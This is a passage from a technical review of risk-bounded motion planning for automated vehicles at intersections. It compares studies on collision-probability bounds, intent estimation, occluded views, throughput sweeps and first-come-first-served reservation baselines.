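In 2021, Nair and colleagues compared feedback with two planners that use fixed plans, in the CARLA driving simulator with a 5% bound. One of the fixed planners used the same normal distributions as the feedback planner, and the other used a more general probability bound. The table shows A's trip time relative to an undisturbed trip, and the share of planning cycles in which the planner found a solution:

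| Manoeuvres | Fixed plan, general bound | Fixed plan, normal distributions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turns left, B drives straight on | 1.10, 99% | 1.10, 100% | 1.23, 100% |
| A turns right, B turns left into the same road | 1.37, 79% | 1.57, 78% | 1.29, 100% |
| Both turn left | 1.37, 83% | 1.21, 93% | 1.15, 100% |

The feedback planner always found a solution, but in the left turn across B's path its travel time was 12% longer than that of the fixed plans. This contradicts the paper's summary that feedback improved or maintained travel times. The fixed plans may have saved time by swerving around B, since they strayed 3.8 and 5.4 metres from the intended path, compared with 1.2 metres for the feedback planner. Each row covers only four starting conditions, so none of these times is precise.

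The 2023 study is stronger evidence, because Nair and colleagues ran the left turn from 50 starting conditions. They used a 2% bound and planned 2 seconds ahead:

| | Fixed plan | Feedback, equal limits | Feedback, optimised limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative trip time | 1.53 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Planning cycles without a solution | 18.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Closest distance to B | 3.9 m | 3.1 m | 3.1 m |
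| Average solving time | 14 ms | 32 ms | 40 ms |

Feedback cut the trip time by 28%, and optimising the risk limits saved only another 1%. Optimising the limits also added 8 milliseconds of computing time, but it reduced failures to find a plan from about one cycle in 60 to one in 800. Having fewer failures may matter more than the time saved, because a planner without a solution has to brake or reuse an old plan.

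Solving the planning problem takes much longer with more traffic. In a lane change with two other cars, the optimised version took 397 milliseconds on average. Sending commands ten times a second in a real test car required splitting the calculation into parts that ran at different rates. That road test used virtual traffic and covered only lane changes.

The optimised version also needs changes before it can enforce a strict bound. It approximates the normal distribution with straight lines that cover safety margins of up to two standard deviations. A two-standard-deviation margin leaves a 2.3% risk, so the approximation as described can't guarantee even the 2% bound used in the test. A bound of one in a million needs a margin of 4.75 standard deviations.

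Neither study reports a collision rate. The simulated car B also tried to keep its distance from A, so the closest distances depend on how both cars drove.

### When to commit

Mustafa and colleagues tested branching plans at a simulated T-junction without traffic rules. The automated car had to pass two others, each with two possible manoeuvres, so there were four combinations to plan for. It planned 5 seconds ahead and branched after 2.4 seconds. The table gives the results of 100 runs per planner:

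| Planner | Average speed | Closest distance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for all manoeuvres | 6.1 m/s | 2.1 m | 0% |
| Branches, forecast probabilities only | 6.6 m/s | 1.9 m | 0% |
| Branches, probabilities updated from observations | 7.0 m/s | 1.6 m | 0% |
| Most likely manoeuvre only | 7.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 3.9% |

Branching with updated probabilities was 15% faster than a single plan for all manoeuvres. In return, the car passed closer to the others and braked later and harder. Planning for only the most likely manoeuvre was faster still, but it caused collisions. (The exact rate, 3.94%, can't be a share of 100 runs, so it may count something else, such as time steps.)

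The branching time sets how long the shared part of the plan must be safe whatever the other drivers intend. If it equals the planning horizon, the plan has no branches and the advantage disappears. Branching earlier made the car faster but raised its highest computed risk. At 2.0 seconds or less, the car sometimes had no plan within the risk bound and carried out the least risky one instead. Otherwise, the exact time mattered little. A version that knew in advance when the other drivers' intentions would become clear averaged 7.05 m/s, compared with 7.02 m/s for a version that always branched at 2.4 seconds. The small effect of the exact time depends on frequent replanning, because a car that followed its first plan to the end could take the wrong branch.

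The planner's bound of 0.05 applies to collision probability multiplied by severity at each time step, not to probability alone. For two cars of equal mass, severity is half their relative speed, so at a relative speed of 10 m/s the bound allows a 1% collision probability. The bound is looser for later steps because the planner discounts risks further ahead.

### Working out what the driver intends

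A car can update its belief about B's manoeuvre with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the previous probability of each manoeuvre by how likely the latest observation would be under that manoeuvre, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A stricter bound requires A to be more certain that B is yielding.

Take the turn with a 10.6% risk if B drives on. Suppose A starts with even odds, and each observation is twice as likely if B is yielding:

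| Risk bound Δ | Highest acceptable probability that B drives on | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.95% | 7 |
| One in a million | 0.00095% | 17 |

If A observes B ten times a second, tightening the bound from 1% to one in a million adds only 1.3 seconds of watching. This estimate is optimistic because observations a tenth of a second apart share many of the same errors, and because B gets closer while A watches, which makes a collision more likely if B doesn't yield.

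In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) built a planner around this kind of updating. They recorded several people driving car B 100 times in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. From the recordings, they calculated a typical path and the spread around it, both for driving on and for slowing to yield. During each test, the software compared B's recent positions with both patterns. It identified the manoeuvre correctly 96% of the time, and its predictions of B's position 4.8 seconds ahead were off by 2 metres on average.

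The planner then searches forward through A's possible actions and what A might observe after each one. It explores the most promising branches first and drops any whose execution risk exceeds Δ. Here the risk is the probability of a near-collision within the planning horizon. At each step, A can turn or stop, and stopping costs more, which discourages unnecessary waiting. In 1,000 left turns per planner, B drove on or yielded at random:

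| Planner | Turns without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both manoeuvres as equally likely | 100% | 9.6 s |
| Assumes that B always yields | 56.8% | 4.8 s |
| Turns when B brakes hard enough | 82.1% | 8.9 s |
| Recognises intentions, Δ = 0.1% | 100% | 8.6 s |

Excluding the turn itself, which takes about 4.8 seconds, recognising intentions cut the average wait from 4.8 to 3.8 seconds. The planner that relied only on braking failed when B slowed slightly and then carried on. There were no collisions in 1,000 turns, which is a good result but is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%, three times the bound.

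A waited longer under a stricter bound because it needed more certainty before turning. Under a looser bound, it sometimes acted on a wrong guess, and at 100% it behaved like the planner that assumes B always yields. The paper gives exact figures only for a lane-change test, where loosening the bound from 0.1% to 1% reduced the average time from 24.7 to 23.2 seconds and led to collisions in 0.2% of trials.

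Two simplifications limit how strict the bound can be. The planner assumes that A measures B's position perfectly, and it saves time by discarding predicted states with a probability below 0.01%. Discarding these states is harmless when the bound is 0.1%, but when the bound is one in a million, each discarded state could carry up to 100 times the allowed risk. Even with these states discarded, planning two steps ahead among three other cars took 0.19 seconds, just within the 0.2 seconds available.

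Zhou, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Joint multi-policy behavior estimation and receding-horizon trajectory planning*, combined intent estimation with predictive control, which isn't limited to a few preset actions. They tested their planner at a T-junction with four other vehicles. The automated car slowed and waited while the other vehicles' intentions were unclear. It edged forward once the intentions of two were fairly clear, and turned left after another stopped to let it in. Planning took 0.42 seconds on average, and estimating the other drivers' behaviour accounted for 78% of that.

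Their chance constraint has a serious flaw. It keeps the car out of places where the probability density of another vehicle's position is above 0.01 per square metre, and they treat this number as a 1% collision probability. But the density falls as the forecast becomes less certain, so enough uncertainty removes the forbidden region entirely. For a manoeuvre with a 50% probability, this happens once the standard deviation exceeds 2.8 metres in each direction, and for one with a 5% probability, 0.9 metres. This is the probability dilution problem again, and a builder should replace the constraint with one of the bounds described earlier.

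### When the view is blocked

Intent recognition is no help with a car that A can't see. McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, divide each lane into short segments and keep a probability that each one contains a car. For hidden segments, this probability comes from how often cars arrive. The risk of going is

**r = Σ Pr(a car is in segment i) × Pr(incident if a car is there)**

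The second factor is 1 if the other car is too close to stop comfortably and 0 if it is too far away to arrive before A clears the intersection. In between, it falls with distance, which allows for drivers who aren't paying attention. Incidents include near misses and cutting someone off, so r isn't the probability of a collision. A may go when r is below the chosen threshold of 0.02.

They chose this threshold so that the car would not wait forever. They put the probability of a car in a hidden segment at 5%, so one hidden segment within another car's stopping distance adds 0.05 to the risk, which is already above the threshold. Waiting at the line doesn't lower that risk, so A could be stuck there forever. The controller therefore makes A creep forward until it can see more of the road.

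Once a segment is in view, repeated observations reduce the risk quickly. The model's sensor has an 85% chance of detecting a car that is present and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't. If cars don't move between segments, one observation without a detection lowers the probability of a car from 5% to 0.8%, and a second lowers it to 0.13%. Six would lower it below one in a million, but only if the sensor's errors are independent. A car that the sensor can't recognise would go undetected all six times.

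In tests with model cars one-tenth of full size, an automated car using a risk model turned left through a stream of six others without touching any in 77% of 30 trials, taking 5.9 seconds on average. With a simple gap rule, the car succeeded in 75% of 20 trials and took 3.8 seconds, so the risk model lengthened the wait without clearly improving safety. A human driving remotely with the same blocked view succeeded in 90% of 20 trials but took 10 seconds. McGill and colleagues tested only one threshold, so the results don't show how much longer the car would wait with a stricter one.

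### Learned forecasts and frozen cars

Newer planners often take their forecasts from neural networks trained on recorded traffic. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (journal publication 2022, posted online 2025) tests its constraints with learned forecasts and real driving data. *Stochastic model-predictive control with uncertainty estimation for autonomous driving at uncontrolled intersections* (2021) also bases its forecasts on human driving, but continually re-estimates their uncertainty for each approaching car. This is sensible because a network's estimate of its own accuracy can be wrong.

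Better forecasts don't necessarily stop a car from freezing. In the 2026 simulations by Xu and colleagues, the chance-constrained planner used for comparison had a forecast for each of the other car's three possible manoeuvres, from a tracking filter instead of a neural network. It collided in 10 of 100 trials and failed to reach its goal in another 32 because it repeatedly found no solution. When the other car turned left, the planner got through in only 6 of 37 trials.

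Their own planner first marks out a safe stretch of A's lane and then plans within it, so it can always find a plan, even if that plan is to stop short of the conflict. It reached the goal in all 100 trials, but took 1.9 times as long as on an empty road. A planner that ignored uncertainty took only 1.2 times the empty-road time in the trials it completed, but collided in 36% of trials.

Another test used a small robot whose zigzag path matched none of the three manoeuvres. The estimated probabilities kept changing, so the automated robot held back and crossed safely in 15.3 seconds instead of about 13. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run.

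### Drivers who react

Many forecasts treat B's movements as independent of A's, although human drivers respond to each other. In Zhou and colleagues' example of merging into dense, slow traffic, a planner that ignores cooperation may rate every way forward as unsafe and keep the vehicle stopped, while a human edges in and others make room. On this view, much of the caution described above comes from overestimating the risk.

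One remedy is to make the forecast depend on A's plan. Zhou and colleagues' estimator predicts whether each driver would accelerate, brake or keep a steady speed in response to A's planned path. Using it increased the average clearance from 6.97 metres, with a forecast that assumes constant speeds, to 7.11 metres. Zhou and colleagues don't compare crossing times, so the result doesn't show that modelling reactions reduces waiting.

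Making B's predicted behaviour depend on A's plan can also lead A to underestimate the risk of going first. Mustafa and colleagues give more weight to manoeuvres of B that avoid A's planned path, so a bolder plan by A raises the predicted chance that B will yield and lowers the computed risk. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that assuming others will respond could be too optimistic. In overtaking tests, Mustafa and colleagues saw a competing planner brake partway through a lane change and rely on the other car to yield, which could have caused a crash if that car had reacted late. B's reaction can also increase the risk, for example if its driver sees A hesitate and speeds up to get through first.

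A rough calculation shows how much modeling B's reaction can lower the estimated risk. Suppose B yields 20% of the time if A waits at the line and 80% of the time if A edges forward, and the collision risk if B drives on is the same 10.6%. The estimated risk of A's turn is then 8.5% if the forecast ignores B's reaction and 2.1% if it includes it. Both exceed a 1% bound, so A still can't turn until it sees B slow down.

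Waiting for B's reaction, as a branching plan does, is therefore safer than assuming it in advance. With a bound of one in a million, even this may not be enough, because A's prediction that B will yield would have to be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. A would then have to wait until B has almost stopped, or until a gap is long enough to be safe even if B drives on.

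## Measuring what a stricter bound costs in throughput

A stricter bound requires larger safety margins, so fewer vehicles get through. A short calculation gives a first estimate of the loss, but sweeps, which simulate the same traffic at several bounds, show larger and more abrupt losses.

### From safety margin to flow

Suppose vehicles from two roads take turns crossing one conflict point at 10 m/s. Each needs 8 m to clear it, which is about right for a 4.5 m car and a 3.5 m lane, plus the safety margin from the half-plane bound. The flow in vehicles per hour is

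**flow = 3,600 × 10 / (8 + z(1 − Δ) × σ)**

where σ is the standard deviation of the distance between two successive vehicles, and Δ covers one pair at one moment.

| Risk bound Δ | σ = 0.5 m | σ = 2 m | σ = 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,170 | 3,410 | 1,970 |
| 1% | 3,930 | 2,850 | 1,350 |
| 0.1% | 3,770 | 2,540 | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 3,650 | 2,330 | 950 |
| One in a million | 3,470 | 2,060 | 780 |

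Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% reduces the flow by 7% when σ is 0.5 m and by 18% when it is 2 m. The reduction is 30% in the last column, which corresponds to a human driver like B, whose arrival time has a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, or 8 m at this speed.

Throughput falls slowly as the bound tightens, because each tenfold tightening adds less to the margin than the one before. It falls faster as uncertainty grows. At a 1% bound, raising σ from 0.5 m to 2 m reduces flow by 28%, four times the reduction from making the bound a hundred times stricter at σ = 0.5 m. Better sensing can offset the effect of a stricter bound. Reducing σ by 37%, whatever its initial value, makes up for tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01%, and halving σ roughly makes up for tightening it from 1% to 0.0001%.

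These mild losses depend on the normal distribution, in which large errors are very rare. They don't apply when the danger is a car that A can't see. For a left turn with a blocked view, Shetty and colleagues give the time that A has to watch an empty lane as

**t = (1/λ) × ln(1/α)**

Here λ is the highest arrival rate of oncoming cars at which turning is acceptable, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong about that rate. With λ at one car every 48 seconds and α = 0.01%, the wait is the 443 seconds mentioned earlier. Making α ten times smaller adds 111 seconds. But making the acceptable collision probability ten times smaller makes λ about ten times smaller, so the wait rises about tenfold, to 74 minutes. That wait is impractical, so a strict bound at such a corner requires a better view or a radio link.

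### Throughput at six bounds

Khonji and colleagues measured throughput at six bounds in the CARLA driving simulator, with automated vehicles only and more than 300 repetitions. Their intersection manager replans every second, and Δ covers all vehicles over one plan. The table gives vehicles per minute:

| Planner | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, one step | 110 | 112 | 156 | 161 | 163 | 162 |
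| Two actions, two steps | 106 | 113 | 157 | 164 | 160 | 166 |
| Two actions, three steps | 95 | 112 | 146 | 155 | 157 | 158 |
| Three actions, one step | 118 | 123 | 156 | 157 | 165 | 165 |
| Three actions, two steps | 105 | 120 | 151 | 157 | 157 | 160 |

Small differences in this table mean little. In the second row, throughput falls from 164 to 160 when the bound is loosened from 5% to 10%, even though a looser bound can't make any single plan worse. The drop could be due to chance, or to one plan leaving the vehicles badly placed for the next.

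In the first row, throughput is about 160 for bounds of 1% or looser and about 110 for bounds of 0.1% or stricter. Tightening the bound from 15% to 1% lowers throughput by only 4%. Tightening it from 1% to 0.1% lowers throughput by 28% in the simulation, but by only 4% in the margin model when σ is 0.5 m.

Above 1%, the bound no longer holds many vehicles back. The intersection has eight approach lanes, so 160 vehicles a minute is one vehicle per lane every 3 seconds. At that rate, the time waiting cars need to set off and clear the intersection probably limits throughput.

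### Why throughput jumps between 0.1% and 1%

Safety margins alone can't explain the jump. The margin model predicts a throughput loss of about 30% between bounds of 1% and 0.01% only if σ is 8 m. Khonji and colleagues' simulated runs had a one-metre limit on tracking errors. If that limit applies along the path as well as sideways, σ for a pair of cars is at most about 1.4 m, and the model predicts a loss of 15% or less. The predicted loss is also spread fairly evenly over the range, whereas nearly all the measured loss comes between 1% and 0.1%.

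The coarse menu of manoeuvres is a better explanation. With two actions, a car sets off now or waits for the next plan, a second later. In the margin model, this rounds the time between cars up to a whole second. With σ = 0.75 m, the flow in vehicles per hour becomes:

| Risk bound | Time needed per car | Cars start at any time | Cars start on whole seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 s | 4,020 | 3,600 |
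| 1% | 0.97 s | 3,690 | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 1.03 s | 3,490 | 1,800 |
| 0.01% | 1.08 s | 3,340 | 1,800 |

Increasing the margin by 0.06 seconds halves the flow, and tightening the bound further does not reduce it again. The bound at which this drop occurs depends on σ. If σ were 0.5 m, the drop would occur between 0.01% and 0.0001%. A real intersection has many conflict points with different shapes, so the drops occur at different bounds and the total flow falls more gradually.

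Adding a third action, a slow version of each manoeuvre, reduces the jump from 44 vehicles a minute to 33 for one-step plans and to 31 for two-step plans. The menu of actions therefore accounts for at least a quarter of the jump. Its full effect could be much larger, because one extra speed still leaves only a coarse choice.

The risk calculation may also contribute. The product formula can count one long overlap several times, so the calculated risk for a pair of cars could be well above 0.1% when the true risk is 0.1%. If so, a better estimate would move the jump to a stricter bound, and throughput at Δ = 0.1% could rise by up to 39%, from 112 to 156.

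A builder can test these explanations in an afternoon. One test is to count the pairs of manoeuvres whose computed risk lies between 0.1% and 1%. The others are to rerun the sweep with cars allowed to start every half second, and again with a risk estimate that counts each collision only once.

The jump also affects the choice of bound. Where the curve is flat, a stricter bound barely reduces throughput, so a designer should choose the strictest bound on that part. In this simulation, a 5% bound would be a poor choice, since a 1% bound allows a fifth of the risk with nearly the same throughput.

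Nobody has measured throughput in this system at bounds near the human crash rate, calculated earlier as about 0.00018% per plan. The further loss of throughput might be small. Vehicles whose paths never meet add no computed risk, so the manager can let them cross together under any bound, which sets a minimum throughput. In the one-step rows, throughput barely changes between bounds of 0.1% and 0.01%, which suggests that it is close to that minimum. In the three-step row, it still drops from 112 to 95.

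### Longer plans and a third action

The three-step planner is the slowest at almost every bound, even though planning further ahead should help. Khonji and colleagues explain that a longer plan has to spread the same Δ over more one-second steps.

A fairer comparison gives each planner the same allowance per second, which means 0.03% for the three-step planner and 0.01% for the one-step planner. At 0.03%, the three-step planner's throughput is about 103 vehicles a minute, interpolated from the measured values, compared with 110 for the one-step planner. The difference in allowance therefore explains about half of the original gap of 15 vehicles a minute. Part of the rest may come from counting a pair's risk in more than one step of the same plan, which uses up the allowance faster.

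Neither explanation accounts for the gap at bounds of 5% and above, where risk hardly limits the plans but the three-step planner still clears 4 to 6 fewer vehicles a minute. The cause may be the objective, which gives a car that leaves in two seconds as much credit as one that leaves now, and more if the waiting-time term is active. A planner that looks three seconds ahead can therefore postpone a departure, replan, and postpone it again. Giving slightly less credit for later progress would remove this incentive.

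The third action, a slow turn, raises throughput by 7% to 10% for one-step plans at the two strictest bounds, because a car turning slowly can fit behind another car that it would come too close to if it turned fast. At looser bounds, the cars can mostly go together without it. For two-step plans, the slow turn lowers throughput by 3 to 7 vehicles a minute at bounds of 1% and above. It counts as progress in the current plan, but it occupies the intersection for longer and can delay cars that the plan doesn't yet include.

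The throughput lost to a stricter bound depends on the planner. Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% reduces throughput by 24% with three actions and one step, but by 35% with two actions and three steps.

### Adding human drivers

Khonji and colleagues also varied the share of human-driven vehicles, using two actions, three steps and a 0.01% bound, and found that throughput fell as the share rose. Human drivers obeyed traffic lights, which turned green for a different side of the intersection each minute, while automated vehicles could enter from any side. A human driver with a green light was equally likely to choose either of two movements, such as turning left or going straight, and the planner had to allow for both until the car's path showed which one the driver had chosen.

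The fall in throughput is therefore due partly to the delay from the lights and partly to uncertainty. A simulation in which human drivers obeyed the lights but announced their turns would separate the two effects. Because only one bound was tested, the results also don't show whether a stricter bound reduces throughput more when human drivers are present. The margin model suggests that it does, since it predicts a loss of 30% for σ = 8 m and 7% for σ = 0.5 m.

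### Other sweeps on the same scale

The left-turn experiment by Liu and colleagues also sweeps the risk bound, with 1,000 trials at each of five values. Because the experiments use different measures, the table gives each result as a fraction of the result at the loosest bound tested in the same experiment. For the left turns, the measure is turns per unit of time, the inverse of the average turning time.

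| Risk bound | Khonji and colleagues (two actions, one step) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 68% | – |
| 0.1% | 69% | – |
| 1% | 96% | 66% |
| 5% | 99% | 67% |
| 10% | 101% | 72% |
| 15% | 100% | – |
| 20% | – | 97% |
| 50% | – | 100% |

Both planners lose about a third of their speed, and most of the loss comes in one jump. The planner of Liu and colleagues can vary its speed continuously, so its jump can't come from having too few speeds to choose from. A more likely cause is the gaps in oncoming traffic, because a car that can't use one gap has to wait for the next. The longest turning time supports this explanation, since it stays at about 13.5 seconds for bounds up to 10% and then drops to 10.2 seconds at 20%.

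The jump comes at a much looser bound for the left turns, but the planner for those turns crashes far less often than its bound allows. It would be fairer to compare planners by their actual collisions than by Δ, but Khonji and colleagues report no collision counts.

Liu and colleagues' results also show that the trade between time and safety can be uneven. Loosening the bound from 10% to 20% saves 2.1 seconds per turn and raises the crash rate by 0.8 percentage points. Loosening it further, to 50%, saves another 0.2 seconds and raises the crash rate by another 3.1 points.

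*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* keeps the bound at 5% but changes what it covers. In 10,000 simulations, an automated lorry with a trailer and a human-driven vehicle approached a crossing without priority rules, each starting 15 m away at 20 km/h. The human driver was at first equally likely to brake or keep going.

| What the 5% bound covers | Lorry crosses first | Collisions |
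|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed (worst-case planner) | 0% | 0% |
| Each decision by the human driver | 0% | 0% |
| Each time step | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| The whole plan | 47.6% | 1.7% |

Applying the risk bound to the whole plan instead of a single time step removed almost two-thirds of the collisions, and the lorry crossed first only slightly less often. Applying a separate bound to each decision was as restrictive as allowing no risk, because such a bound doesn't account for how unlikely the situation was to arise.

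A cruder approximation of the whole-plan bound let the lorry cross first in 47.1% of runs and had no collisions. The exact version used all the risk it was allowed, gained half a percentage point and collided in 1.7% of runs. It followed its target speed and path more closely, with a 14% lower planning cost, but few passengers would accept the collisions in return. These runs had no replanning. In a lane-change test with replanning, the scope of the bound made little difference, although that test had only 100 runs per planner.

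*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a worst-case planner crossed an unsignalised intersection first in 2.6% of runs, compared with 46.2% for a planner that moved in ways that tested the other driver's intentions and switched to worst-case planning when the vehicles came close. However, crossing first is a poor measure of throughput, because when one car yields the other goes, and both may clear the intersection in the same time regardless of the order.

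Bai and colleagues swept the bound for their intersection manager, with 500 runs for each setting. The table gives the number of collisions, with Δ covering one pair at one time step:

| Risk bound | 5 vehicles | 10 vehicles | 15 vehicles | 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Across all four traffic levels, collisions fell from 11 to 2 when the bound went from 1% to 0.1%, then rose to 5 at 0.01%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise could easily be. Bai and colleagues attribute the rise to margins so large that the planner sometimes finds no solution, which is plausible because a vehicle without a valid plan depends on its fallback. They recommend 0.1% as a balance between safety and efficiency, but the table supports only the safety claim because they don't give passing times for these bounds.

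### How to run a sweep

The most important choice is how much traffic to simulate. *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018) derives delay mathematically for two crossing lanes and relates it to traffic density, how evenly traffic is split between the lanes, the time gap between vehicles and the order in which they pass. Comparing risk bounds at only one traffic level can therefore miss or exaggerate the throughput lost to a strict bound.

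A basic queueing formula shows the size of this effect. Treat the intersection as a single queue with random arrivals, where each vehicle takes a fixed time s and the intersection is busy for a share ρ of the time. The average wait is ρs / (2(1 − ρ)). Using Khonji and colleagues' throughput as the capacity gives:

| Vehicles arriving per minute | Average wait, Δ = 0.01% (capacity 110) | Average wait, Δ = 1% (capacity 156) |
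|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |
| 60 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| 100 | 2.7 s | 0.3 s |
| 108 | 15 s | 0.4 s |
| 120 | grows without limit | 0.6 s |

Real waits are longer, because cars also lose time slowing down and starting again, but the pattern should hold. Vitale and colleagues simulated one arrival every 2 seconds on average, or 30 a minute, to match the peak hour at a central intersection in a medium-sized city. At that rate, the stricter bound would have almost no effect, but at 120 arrivals a minute it would add ten cars to the queue every minute.

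A sweep should therefore include light traffic, traffic close to capacity, and saturation, where a car is always waiting in every lane. At saturation, it should measure flow over a long period, leaving out the first few minutes while queues form. Below saturation, flow equals demand at every bound, so the sweep should measure delay, the extra time a car takes compared with crossing an empty intersection. Average delay can hide a left-turning car that never gets to go, so the results should also give the longest waits and the delay for each movement. These figures should include cars still waiting when the simulation ends.

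The tested bounds should be closest together where throughput changes quickly. Khonji and colleagues have no measurement between 0.1% and 1%, where nearly all of the change occurs. Adding 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5% would show whether throughput jumps once or several times. The scope of Δ, the planning horizon and the replanning rate should stay fixed throughout. The model of uncertainty should too, because modelling uncertainty made Bai and colleagues' negotiating planner faster and safer. Repeating the sweep with twice the position error would show whether better sensors would raise throughput more than a looser bound.

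Simulations should test every bound on the same traffic. A random seed is the number that determines a simulation's arrivals and errors, so using the same seeds for every bound removes much of the noise from the comparison. If the results of matching runs have a correlation of 0.8, this is as precise as running five times as many unmatched simulations. The report should state the spread between runs as well as the average.

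Studies should also report, with each throughput figure, the number of actual collisions, the number of vehicles that crossed, and the share of planning cycles without a solution. Otherwise, a planner can look efficient because its fallback drives through when the planner finds no safe plan. Runs with a collision should stay in the results. Liu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues in their 2019 left-turn test, average turning time over successful trials only, which leaves out any delay a crash would cause.

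That delay can make throughput higher under the stricter bound. Suppose each collision closes the intersection for 30 minutes. With a 1% bound, 156 vehicles cross per minute while the intersection is open. With a 0.01% bound and no collisions, 110 cross per minute. If the 1% bound leads to more than one collision per 11,000 vehicles, its average throughput, including closures, falls below 110 vehicles per minute.

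## Comparing the planner with first-come-first-served and fixed rules

A throughput of 110 or 156 vehicles a minute is hard to judge without measurements from another way of running the same intersection. The usual baseline is first-come-first-served (FCFS), which gives vehicles permission to cross in order of arrival. Others are stop signs, minimum gaps and traffic lights. Each of these has its own settings, and choosing them badly can make any new planner look good by comparison.

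### The reservation protocol

Many versions of FCFS descend from the system that Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, built for automated vehicles. It works as follows:

1. An approaching car sends the intersection manager its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration limits and its intended direction.
2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. It first assumes that the car accelerates to full speed, and if that fails, it tries a constant speed.
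3. If the car would need a tile that another car has reserved for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise, it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation.
4. A rejected car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a reservation.

Two further rules keep requests from interfering with each other. After a rejection, the manager ignores the car for half a second or half the time left until its arrival, whichever is shorter, so cars close to the intersection can ask more often. The comparison in the printed algorithm is backwards and needs to be reversed in any implementation of the baseline. The manager also rejects requests from cars further back in the same lane until the rejected car has a reservation. Otherwise, the cars behind could reserve the tiles that the front car needs.

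The protocol doesn't compute a collision probability. To allow for errors, the manager keeps each tile reserved for a short time before and after the car is due, and adds a small fixed margin around the car. Lost messages cause delay but no collisions, because a car that receives no confirmation doesn't enter.

### Stop signs, gaps and traffic lights

Dresner and Stone model an all-way stop as FCFS in which the intersection manager accepts requests only from cars that have stopped at the line. They simulated an intersection with three lanes in each direction and measured delay relative to an ideal case in which cars can pass through one another. The stop sign added about 3 seconds of delay in light traffic and more as traffic grew, while FCFS never added more than 1 second. A real stop sign would cause longer delays, since the manager times each start more precisely than a driver could.

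A single automated car can use gap acceptance instead. Car A turns left if the oncoming car, B, is at least a fixed number of seconds away. In the running example, a 1% risk bound requires a gap of 4.9 seconds, so a designer might adopt 4.9 seconds as a fixed rule. The risk then depends on how well A can predict B's arrival:

| Standard deviation of B's arrival time | Collision risk with a fixed 4.9 s gap | Gap that a 1% bound requires |
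|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | about 1 in a million | 3.9 s |
| 0.8 s | 0.9% | 4.9 s |
| 1.6 s | 12% | 6.7 s |

If the uncertainty never changed, a well-chosen gap rule and a chance constraint would lead to the same decisions. A simulation that uses the same position error in every encounter therefore can't show what the chance constraint adds.

Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. A car waiting at the line isn't on course to hit anything, so for A the rule has to use the time until B reaches the conflict point at its present speed. That makes it a gap rule with a crude forecast of B's arrival. If B is 50 metres away at 10 m/s, the rule gives 5 seconds, but if B is accelerating at 2 m/s², it arrives in 3.7 seconds.

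Traffic lights vary more than any other baseline. A fixed-time light repeats the same cycle whatever the traffic, while an actuated light adjusts its green periods when it detects vehicles. Dresner and Stone tested fixed cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. The short cycle worked best in light traffic and the longer ones in heavy traffic, because every change of lights wastes some time. *Slower but Faster* (2026) compares five strategies: roundabouts, a default 90-second plan, actuated signals and two kinds of self-organising signal, which respond to local measurements. One of the self-organising signals minimises total waiting time unless that would make vehicles wait too long.

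For mixed traffic, Dresner and Stone combine traffic lights with reservations. Human drivers obey the lights, and automated cars may also cross on red if they have a reservation. Khonji and colleagues handle human drivers similarly, so this policy would be a natural baseline for their mixed-traffic test.

### What first-come-first-served does well

FCFS is easy to build and explain. According to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), it needs the least information of any reservation policy. The manager adds each new car to the end of a list, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cars, while the time for an exact search over crossing orders grows exponentially.

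Serving cars in order also prevents a left-turning car from waiting forever, which an optimiser might allow. Lu and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory*, prove that traffic can't deadlock and every car eventually crosses under their own method, which handles requests one at a time. Only the front car in each lane may send a request, and the manager adjusts the requested trajectory until it fits instead of rejecting it. The manager also checks the exact rectangles that cars will occupy, so it doesn't need a grid, which would be slow to compute if fine and waste space if coarse.

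### What keeping the order costs

Suppose four cars arrive from the north, east, south and west, in that order, all going straight. The north and south cars can cross together, and so can the east and west cars, so two turns are enough. A strict first-come-first-served queue needs four turns, because no car may go before an earlier arrival and each car's path crosses that of the car that arrived just before it.

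Dresner and Stone's manager would also do it in two turns. After rejecting the east car, it still accepts the south car, whose tiles are free. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* notes that FCFS doesn't strictly follow the order of requests. A strict queue and a reservation system can both be called FCFS and still differ by a factor of two.

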